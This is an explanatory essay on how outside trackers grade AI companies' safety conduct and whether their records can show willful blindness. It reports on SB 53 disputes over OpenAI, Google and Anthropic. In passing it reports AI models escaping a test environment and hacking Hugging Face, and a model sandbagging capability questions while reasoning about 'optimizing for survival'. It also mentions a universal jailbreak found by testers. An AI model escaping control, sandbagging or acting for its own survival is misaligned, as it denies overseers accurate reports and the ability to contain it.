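# Independent trackers of AI companies' safety conduct as evidence

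## What the trackers are and what willful blindness means

Several small organisations outside the AI industry keep trackers, which are public records of how AI companies deal with the dangers of their own systems. The best known come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that describes itself as a watchdog; AI Lab Watch, a website that one analyst built; the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies; and SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. All four rely heavily on documents that the companies publish, which they turn into dated allegations, percentages or letter grades. Critics of the companies cite the results, sometimes to argue that a developer deliberately avoided finding out how dangerous its systems were.

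In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times that year (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, committing to assess each new model for four kinds of danger and assign it a risk tier from one to three for each. One of the four is loss of control, in which humans can no longer control an AI system. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but gave no tier in any category in its published reports on these models. It did publish tests under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project that policy includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI had also disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a contained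 test environment and reached the internet.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, it said, and the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. (The announcement from OpenAI does list loss of control among the areas of risk assessment that the newer document covers.)

The allegation that Nolan and Forlini report concerns a missing document, not the reason it is missing. When a company warns the public about a danger, promises to assess it, and publishes no assessment, a critic can easily conclude that the company would rather not know. But OpenAI may have made the assessment and kept it private, thought that its older policy was enough, put the work off, or avoided it on purpose, and the public record is consistent with all of these. What does such a record prove about a company,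 and in particular about what the people inside it believed and intended?

### The legal test for willful blindness

The legal term for the charge of not wanting to know is willful blindness, and the US Supreme Court set out a test for it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). WIPO, the UN intellectual property agency, reproduces the opinion. SEB, a French firm, held a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, needed a fryer to supply to an American company, so it bought one of SEB's in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents but did not tell him the design was a copy, and he failed to find SEB's patent.

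SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe, which in the Court's reading requires knowledge that the sales infringe a patent. The record held no direct evidence that Pentalpha had known of the patent before April 1998, when its American customer told it of a lawsuit. The Court nevertheless upheld the verdict against Pentalpha, because willful blindness can stand in for knowledge. It has two parts:

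- The defendant personally thinks it highly probable that some fact is true.
- The defendant does something on purpose to keep from finding out whether it is.

The lower court had applied a weaker test, requiring only a "known risk" of infringement and "deliberate indifference" to that risk. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, rejected both parts. A known risk can fall well short of a high probability, and willful blindness requires doing something to stay ignorant, which indifference does not. Lawyers at Miller & Chevalier, an American law firm, consider the requirement of deliberate acts particularly important because few if any courts had previously demanded separate proof of them.

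Pentalpha's conduct met both parts of the test. It had researched the market and thought SEB's technology worth copying, and its president, a named inventor on many US patents, knew that goods made for foreign markets usually lack US patent markings. These facts were evidence of belief. The deliberate act was Pentalpha's silence towards the lawyer, and the Court could imagine no motive for it except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability". This evidence came from a five-day trial at which the president testified, and even then the Court decided only that a jury could have inferred willful blindness.

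The opinion briefly mentions a used-car salesman, an example that helps distinguish willful blindness from related states of mind. Suppose he sells a car with flood damage.

- He has actual knowledge if his mechanic has shown him the waterlogged wiring.
- He is willfully blind if the smell and the suspiciously low price have convinced him that the car was very probably in a flood, and he tells the mechanic not to lift the carpets.
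- He is reckless if he knows that cars from this auction carry a substantial risk of flood damage and sells this one anyway, without looking.
- He is negligent if the thought never crosses his mind, though it should have.

The salesman is willfully blind because of the instruction to the mechanic. Merely failing to inspect the car would not be willful blindness, even if he should have inspected it.

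Justice Kennedy dissented, writing that willful blindness "is not knowledge" because a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that the willfully blind are always as guilty as those who know, since their guilt may depend on why they chose to stay ignorant. But he observed that a jury has no direct access to a defendant's mind and must often infer knowledge from conduct. Trackers are records of conduct, so they are at least the general kind of evidence that a jury could use to infer knowledge.

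### Safety frameworks and thresholds

A willfully blind AI company would typically avoid learning that a model has become dangerous in a way specified in the company's own safety framework. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that studies how to test AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted a framework that September. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

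Most of these frameworks center on thresholds, levels of capability or risk that require a stated response. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that METR quotes, has two. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI commits to not releasing such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even while it is still developing the model. The company runs tests, compares the results with the threshold, and adds protections or holds the model back. It describes the tests and safeguards in a system card (some companies call it a model card),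 a report published with the model.

The frameworks differ considerably. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. Some of those conditions have since softened. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. METR also found that only seven of the twelve frameworks included an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, so that the tests do not underestimate it. This matters for willful blindness because a company can fail to notice that a model has crossed a threshold if it tests weakly, as well as if it doesn't test at all. A company that tests weakly also has a record of testing that can make it look diligent.

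### The Seoul commitments and SB 53

Most of these frameworks exist because companies promised to publish them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later. The text, which appears in an online archive of AI policy as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets a deadline for only one promise, that each signatory would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

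The signatories also promised to assess risks before releasing a model and, as appropriate, during training. They would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. They also promised to be open about how they did this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a disproportionate degree. Their approaches may "evolve", provided that they explain the changes publicly. The text contains no penalties, so a signatory that missed the deadline or published something with little substance risked only its reputation, and only if someone was tracking compliance.

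California made part of this compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that he had vetoed, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) recounts. The statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must:

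- publish a safety framework and comply with it, covering among other things its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from using its models internally;
- publish, with every new or substantially modified model, summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it made under the framework and their results (a system card can serve for this);
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
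- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send that office summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use.

A "catastrophic" risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The statute lists three ways such an incident could happen, including a model evading the control of its developer or user.

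The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million. An earlier version of the bill had set it at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, so the Midas Project can take its case to the press or to the Attorney General but not to court. The law also doesn't prescribe what a framework must promise. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini and Nolan. Companies must then follow the rules they chose, but SaferAI researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating one's own framework.

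The penalty clause does not mention state of mind, so a company that fails to comply with its framework is liable whether the failure was deliberate or the result of confusion. Good faith is a defence only to a different charge, making materially false or misleading statements. Therefore, even if the Attorney General proved all of the Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI, that would not prove willful blindness.

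The law also keeps much of this information from the public. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and these are exempt from California's public records law, so an outsider cannot tell whether an assessment was filed or never made. Incident reports are also confidential, and companies must file them only in narrow circumstances. Loss of control, for example, counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law did not cover the 2026 episode in which OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state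 to strengthen it, as *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported.

New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the state trusts companies under these laws to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. Trackers are an unofficial attempt to verify those claims, without any power to demand documents.

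### The four trackers, their entries and their scores

| Tracker | Who runs it | First and latest edition | What it examines | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project's commitment trackers | Nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston | A running record, not editions; charges as recent as September 2026 | Whether companies keep their public promises and follow their own frameworks | Dated allegations |
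| AI Lab Watch | One analyst, Zach Stein-Perlman | Launched in 2024; a website revised in place | Many areas of safety practice, including frameworks | Weighted scores |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, with a panel of outside experts | November 2024; July 2026 (fourth edition) | Practice in six domains, from public documents and a company survey | Letter grades |
| SaferAI's ratings | SaferAI's own researchers | First ratings in 2024; full study in December 2025 | Written safety frameworks only | Percentages |

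The last column doesn't show a difference that matters for any use of the trackers as evidence. An entry is a single dated allegation, tied to a source that a reader can check. An example is "OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without publishing a risk tier for loss of control." Anyone can check that claim against the framework and the system card, and OpenAI can answer it.

Many tracker entries depend on how one reads a promise, so checking the facts does not always settle them. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI answered that the framework requires those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that it believed the model lacked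 this ability. OpenAI also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that it did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not definitively prove the lack of autonomy, given that a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for autonomous work. They disagreed about what OpenAI had promised and what it could know about its own model, but nobody in the exchange disputed that the model had been released without the safeguards. A reader who has the documents can at least follow the argument and take a side.

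A score is a number or letter grade that combines many judgments about a company. Each question a tracker's makers use to judge the company is called a criterion, or an indicator in the Future of Life Institute's vocabulary. The simplest method is to mark each criterion, multiply each mark by a weight and add up the results. The total doesn't show how the company did on each criterion. If four criteria have equal weight, a company with full marks on two and zero on the others scores 50 per cent, and so does a company with half marks on all four, even though the first may have no plan for testing a model before release.

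How much of that information a reader can recover depends on what the makers publish. Stelling and colleagues applied 65 criteria to twelve frameworks and printed a supporting quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 resulting judgments, so a reader can check the basis for any of their scores. The Future of Life Institute averages the grades of seven panel members, who weight the indicators at their own discretion, and keeps each member's grades confidential. Neither kind of score alone identifies an occasion when someone at a company acted to avoid learning a fact, though an entry could if the act left a public trace.

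Scores can be judged by two standards from measurement theory, reliability and validity. Reliability is how far the same evidence gets the same score from different raters or at different times. If two careful analysts read the same framework and one gives half marks where the other gives none, the score depends partly on who read it. Stelling and colleagues list subjective judgment among the limitations of their study. Validity is how far a score measures what its makers or users say it measures. A rating of written frameworks could be perfectly reliable and still be a poor guide to how hard a company looks for danger in its models, because documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, as Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge.

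## The Midas Project's record of kept and broken commitments

The Midas Project publishes three records of how AI companies behave. The Seoul Tracker is a report card on the companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Watchtower is a running log of changes to companies' safety policies and of what the group regards as violations of them. The OpenAI Files is a dossier on a single company. The group says on its website that it documents cases of backtracking and then publicly presses the company until it adopts the necessary safeguards. It therefore judges whether companies broke their promises while campaigning to change their behavior, which is a good reason to check its entries against the original documents. When checked this way, its main entries from 2025 and 2026 are mostly accurate about what happened, but establishing what the company had promised is usually harder.

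### The Seoul Tracker

Tyler Johnston put the tracker online on 10 February 2025, the day by which the signatories had promised to publish a safety framework. It covers five components of the promise, which probably correspond to the first five numbered paragraphs of the commitments, which AGORA reproduces. Those paragraphs cover risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards, procedures for a model that exceeds a threshold, and continued investment in all of these. An outsider can check a published framework for the first four. The fifth concerns effort over time, which a company can promise in a framework but hardly demonstrate there.

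Nine days later the Midas Project (2025) announced the results in a press release. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six of the sixteen companies received an F. Ten companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to fulfil every component in public. The group found vague risk thresholds at all the companies, but it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing dangers that safety experts had warned about, such as biological weapons and "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

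If ten companies fell short on some component, the other six fulfilled all five, yet none of them got more than a B-. The grades must therefore reflect the quality of the promises as well as whether companies made them. Anyone can check whether a company has published thresholds, but graders could disagree about whether those thresholds are precise enough for a B. At the launch, Johnston wrote, "Don't take the grades too seriously," described them as "one opinionated take," and asked readers to tell him if anything surprised them or if he had missed something. His impression was that the frameworks differed mainly in how vague they were.

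Others repeated the numbers without his warning. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, wrote in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that a civil society tracker had "found" six companies fully compliant, four partially compliant and six short of the commitments. The agency attributed the tally correctly but left out the caveat, which makes one advocate's judgment of sixteen companies look like a measurement.

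Johnston hoped the report card would show outsiders that some voluntary frameworks deserve more trust than others, and rough grades can do that. But they are weak evidence of willful blindness, because a company that published no framework by February 2025 may still have tested its models carefully.

### Watchtower and the OpenAI Files

A Watchtower entry typically has four parts: a promise, what the company later did, the gap between them, and the company's reply if it gave one. The case of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is simple enough to show all four:

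- In February 2025 xAI published an eight-page draft of a safety framework, and it promised an updated version by 10 May.
- The date passed without one, and xAI published a more complete version only in August.
- The company was thus about three months late by its own date and six months late by the Seoul deadline.
- It gave no official explanation when it missed the date in May.

AIChief's *Elon Musk’s xAI Fails to Deliver Promised AI Safety Report* mentions the May deadline. This rewrite of a TechCrunch story wrongly places the February draft at the Seoul summit, which was held nine months earlier. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an overview of recent Watchtower entries for the Midas Project's newsletter, covers the August version. It describes that version as six months past a "self-imposed deadline", which mixes up the February and May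 dates.

These slips are small, and the entry is still about as solid as a tracker entry can be. xAI set itself a date and missed it, which is clear without interpreting any wording. The entry doesn't show why. xAI had some reason to be reluctant to commit to thresholds, since the August version contained a numerical limit on dishonesty that its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded a week later. But it is a guess that this caused the delay, because the missed deadline alone doesn't reveal the motive.

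The Midas Project describes the OpenAI Files as the most comprehensive collection to date of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, the integrity of its leaders and its organizational culture, compiled from credible reports and insider accounts. People who worked at a company can sometimes testify to what its leaders knew and wanted, which published policies rarely show, so the Files could come closer than anything in Watchtower to evidence of the leaders' state of mind. But the Files are second-hand, and the Midas Project selected their contents as concerns. It says they reveal how OpenAI "has drifted from its original mission", so it presents the collection as support for a conclusion. OpenAI later subpoenaed the Midas Project. Anyone using an account from the Files should go back to the person who gave it and ask what that person was in a position to see.

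### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons longer before answering. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google commits to evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any new evaluations.

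According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the Midas Project followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had probably been running on the new model all along. If so, users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the older one.

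The inference is plausible because the timing and the jump in performance both fit it. But the gap in scores overstates the case somewhat, because it compares a mode built for long reasoning with the ordinary model, and longer reasoning can raise a score without any change to the underlying model. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would be more informative.

It is also not entirely clear that Google broke its promise. The words Gallagher quotes commit Google to evaluating an updated model, and Google says it did. If that is true, Google may have been secretive in withholding the results from the public, but it did not avoid learning them. If it is false, Google's conduct was much worse, but outsiders have no way to tell whether it is. Google's second answer also seems inconsistent with its first, since it would have had little need for additional evaluations if the old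 ones applied.

### Anthropic's compliance document and the end of its pause commitment

For years, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, promised that if a model reached certain capabilities, Anthropic would put certain safeguards in place or pause. Gallagher considers this the strongest commitment any frontier AI company had made. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, suggesting that the law would require all companies to explain how they evaluate and reduce risks from their models.

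Shortly before the law took effect, however, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner. It defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic was therefore legally bound by a framework that left most decisions to the company, rather than by its more detailed policy. OpenAI now has two documents as well, and in the September dispute over GPT-6 Astra, the company and its critics disagreed about how the two relate.

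Gallagher goes further and writes that the compliance document "was designed to be easy to pass". The evidence for this intent is the thinness of the text and the timing, but both also fit ordinary legal caution. Lawyers tend to cut such documents down because every loose phrase in an enforceable promise is a liability, and a company can fully intend to keep a promise and still not want a court to interpret it. The entry establishes that much of what Anthropic had promised in public fell outside the document it offered for legal compliance, which matters whatever the intent.

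In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. This looks more like a withdrawn promise than a secretly broken one, because Anthropic explained the change publicly, as the Seoul commitments require. But companies that signed those commitments also promised not to develop a model whose risks they cannot contain, and it is debatable whether Anthropic changed its approach to that promise or abandoned it.

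Anthropic's explanations are unusually interesting as evidence because they include an insider's account of a motive for not finding a danger, which the public record hardly ever contains. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that the old framework had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A model that crossed certain thresholds would have forced a damaging slowdown on Anthropic while its competitors kept building. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". But Karnofsky also said that he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under the pressure he described. He was defending the decision to drop the commitment, so he had some reason to stress how badly it had worked.

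Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this pressure in July 2024. They argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing providers who pay for training runs will not accept commitments that cut into their returns. Gallagher gives a similar explanation. She writes that commitments are weakening because companies write and judge their own rules, and explicitly not because the people involved are negligent. Anyone who cites Watchtower as proof of willful blindness is therefore claiming more than its publisher does in that explanation.

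### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Five days later Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's allegation that the release had broken SB 53. The allegation is a chain of four claims, and they are not equally well supported:

- OpenAI treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity.
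- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment for such a model.
- OpenAI used the model without those safeguards.
- A company that departs from its framework in this way violates SB 53.

Nobody disputes the High classification. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on the day of release that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. In one, a set of simulated network attacks, it completed 80 per cent of the scenarios, against 53 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI was more guarded in the card than Altman was, writing that these results did not prove High capability, but that it could not rule the capability out and was therefore applying the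 classification as a precaution.

The dispute is mostly about one table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For each threshold, the table gives a definition, the "associated risk of severe harm" and a list of "risk-specific safeguard guidelines". At the High cybersecurity threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse for external deployment, to stop customers from using the model for attacks. It also requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", to protect against the model itself working against its developers. A model that is good at hacking could get around the monitoring and isolated test environments that OpenAI uses to control its models, and so undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

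The item on misalignment does not mention long-range autonomy, the further condition OpenAI relied on. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to cause a High-level harm, such as a cyberattack. The condition appears instead in the table's risk column, where OpenAI explains why a model that can bypass its controls would be dangerous "in conjunction with" this ability.

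OpenAI's reading has some support. The framework's general rule is that safeguards must sufficiently minimize the associated risk, and the table describes this risk as arising only together with long-range autonomy. If the risk is absent, the safeguard is unnecessary. The plain wording of the safeguard supports the critics, as does a second table that deals with long-range autonomy directly. If a model has that ability and High capability in any tracked category, including cybersecurity, the second table suggests requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment. If the cybersecurity item also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to this rule.

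On balance the critics have the better reading, though it is not absurd to call the table "ambiguous", because it places a condition beside a requirement without making clear whether the condition limits the requirement. Gallagher reports that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed with Nathan Calvin that the wording was not ambiguous. Their agreement lends some support to the critics' reading, but they were working from the same public text as everyone else and had no additional evidence of what OpenAI meant.

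OpenAI explained its intended meaning in a note in the system card on the day of release, and promised to make it more explicit in future versions of the framework. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before releasing the model. The timing does weaken OpenAI's position, because explaining a rule just when it becomes inconvenient invites suspicion, even if the explanation is honest. Whether the note was a clarification or a change could also matter legally, since SB 53 requires companies to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks.

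OpenAI describes a substantial set of protections against misuse of the model, including training it to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring of conversations, action against suspicious accounts and identity checks for some users. Outside testers found weaknesses in these protections. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, needed about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around a model's restrictions. The allegation, however, is about risk from the model itself rather than misuse by customers.

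OpenAI comes close to conceding the facts on that risk. It had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but it reviewed activity only after it had happened. It wrote that this monitoring was not good enough at preventing harm, or at stopping a model from subverting other safeguards, to be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. OpenAI did think the monitoring suggested that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. The framework's condition of large-scale internal deployment was probably met too, because OpenAI described the monitoring as a large-scale system that covered all internal use of Codex through its standard tools.

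The Midas Project found the gap by comparing a passage deep in a long OpenAI technical document with an older promise, rather than through a leak or an investigation. Gallagher loosely paraphrases OpenAI as acknowledging that its measures "may not appear to meet" the required standard. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring was inadequate for a safeguards report, and separately that readers might think the framework required more than OpenAI had intended.

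Whether the model was autonomous matters only if OpenAI's reading of the framework is right. The company told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", based on proxy evaluations and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders who oversee the framework. OpenAI also admitted in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied instead on tests of related skills, such as TerminalBench, which measures work at a computer's command line.

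Other results in the same document are mixed. The model solved none of the attacks set by Irregular, a security company, which required planning over several stages. But OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis, although the center's experts were using it and the framework's definition concerns a model that nobody directs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. These examples came from subjects such as biology and chemistry, but they are a reason to be cautious about any test in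 which a low score is reassuring.

OpenAI also handled the two uncertainties differently. It could not rule out High cyber capability, so it assumed the model had it. It could not measure long-range autonomy well either, but it assumed from the lack of evidence that the model did not have it. Assuming the capability in both cases would have triggered the safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as the judgment of experts who had seen far more of the model than outsiders, but OpenAI did not give one in the system card.

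If the critics are right about the framework, the company plausibly violated SB 53, though no court has decided how much room a company has to interpret its own promises. A representative of the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI safety and transparency. The office would not comment on any investigation or confirm whether there was one.

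### How the claim grew in the retelling

Fortune revised Nolan's article on the day it appeared. A financial news site apparently still carries the original headline, which began "OpenAI appears to have violated California’s AI safety law" and attributed the claim to a watchdog only at the end. Fortune changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and moved the company's statement that it had complied higher up in the story. It also clarified that OpenAI had meant the note in the system card to explain ambiguous wording. The allegation stayed the same, and the article still opens with the claim that OpenAI "may have violated" the law. But many people see only a headline, and the first one presented a contested reading of a table as an apparent offence.

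Others were less careful. *Regulatory Storm Clouds Gather Over OpenAI's Latest Release* (2026), posted on an AI news site six days later, says the Midas Project "formally" alleged a violation and puts OpenAI at the center of a potential "legal battle", though the Attorney General had announced nothing and no battle had begun. It also says the dispute is over whether OpenAI had put in place the safeguards "required by law", although OpenAI had written the requirement itself. This makes a narrow complaint about protections against misalignment sound like a charge that OpenAI had released a dangerous model with nothing to contain it.

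*California's AI Safety Law Gets Its First Test Case* gets almost all of the story wrong. It attributes the complaint to a "Center for AI Accountability" and says it concerns a release on 28 January. It describes OpenAI's alleged violation as failing to file a safety assessment with a "California AI Safety Board" thirty days before release, but SB 53 requires no such filing. It also says that OpenAI declined to comment and that the Attorney General's office confirmed receiving the complaint. In fact, OpenAI had given Fortune a statement, and the office had refused to confirm anything.

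The Midas Project is not to blame for any of this, and its complaint was much more specific than the retellings. But someone who reads the claim in a later article may believe that California has charged OpenAI with releasing an unsafe model. Checking the original complaint means reading two documents, which takes perhaps an hour.

### The July 2026 hack and the "Critical" threshold

In February OpenAI had described the combination of hacking skill and autonomy as a risk to prepare for before more capable systems arrived. The risk became more concrete on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed that an attacker had broken into its systems through a malicious dataset and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable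 one that OpenAI had not yet released.

The models' behavior in July shows that the risk was serious enough that OpenAI would have done well to prepare for it early. Escaping a test environment and attacking another company is very close to the danger that safeguards against misalignment are meant to address. But this does not prove that the Midas Project was right in February. These were newer models, so their behavior does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy five months earlier, and it cannot settle what a table written in April 2025 requires.

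The hack also raised the question of whether OpenAI had reached Critical, the highest threshold in its Preparedness Framework. A model has Critical capability in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out entirely new strategies for attacking well-defended targets when given only a general goal. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

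An attack on one platform does not satisfy the first description, which requires many critical systems. The second is harder to rule out, since it depends on how well Hugging Face had defended itself, whether the models' strategy was new, and how much direction the models had received. OpenAI knows far more about the last two points than anyone outside the company, and it also decides what counts as "novel" or "hardened". This leaves more room for interpretation than the February dispute, where outsiders could compare two published texts.

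OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in September. Either it had concluded that its models were below the Critical threshold, or it believed it had specified adequate safeguards. The release alone doesn't show which, and it doesn't show that OpenAI ignored the question. But a company in this position has a strong incentive to conclude that the threshold is still some way off. Karnofsky described a similar incentive at Anthropic.

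The hack had a political effect before any visible legal effect. When OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 that August, its proposal included monitoring models during training. Goryachev, who advises the California State University system on AI, pointed out that this would require more of companies than the existing rules on deployment. A company would have to record how a system behaved during development, including in runs it never meant to release. These records would be far better evidence of what a company knew than anything the Midas Project can collect now, if someone outside the company could see them.

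No official finding on the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation appears to have become public since February. The Attorney General's office does not confirm or deny investigations, so its silence does not indicate whether it is investigating.

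## AI Lab Watch: one analyst's weighted scorecard

On 30 April 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a website meant to compare whole companies rather than individual promises. He listed actions that AI companies could take to make their systems safer, looked up what each company was doing, and scored it. Stein-Perlman (2024) described the project in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people". Friends gave him advice and one did most of the web development, but the judgments were his own.

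He had hoped the site would attract attention, but he told a reader that he had realized weeks before the launch that it wouldn't. He thought a version built for publicity would need a credible organization behind it, recognizable experts to do the scoring, and criteria that more people could accept. He expected someone else to produce one soon. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its AI Safety Index, with a panel of outside experts.

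Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025, brought it up to date as of 13 July, and stopped maintaining it in September. Its scores predate SB 53 and every model in the 2026 disputes about OpenAI, so anyone who quotes them as current is using outdated evidence.

### How the scores add up

Stein-Perlman scored each company on many criteria, such as whether it lets outsiders test its models for dangerous capabilities (a criterion in the 2024 version). He grouped the criteria into seven categories and weighted each criterion to get a percentage for each category. He then weighted the categories to get a total. The table shows the calculation for the two companies that scored highest in July 2025, using the category scores and weights that AI Lab Watch published. "Scheming" means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims while working to get around their safety measures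 and gain power.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points towards total | Google DeepMind's score | Points towards total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.88 | 29% | 7.83 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 0.63 | 8% | 1.68 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.52 | 56% | 7.84 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 1.44 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.36 | 5% | 0.60 |
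| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 2.80 | 13% | 1.04 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.84 | 26% | 1.56 |
| Total | 100% | | 27.47 | | 21.03 |

The published totals were 27 per cent for Anthropic, 21 for Google DeepMind, 17 for OpenAI, 5 for Meta, 3 each for xAI and Microsoft, and 1 for the Chinese company DeepSeek.

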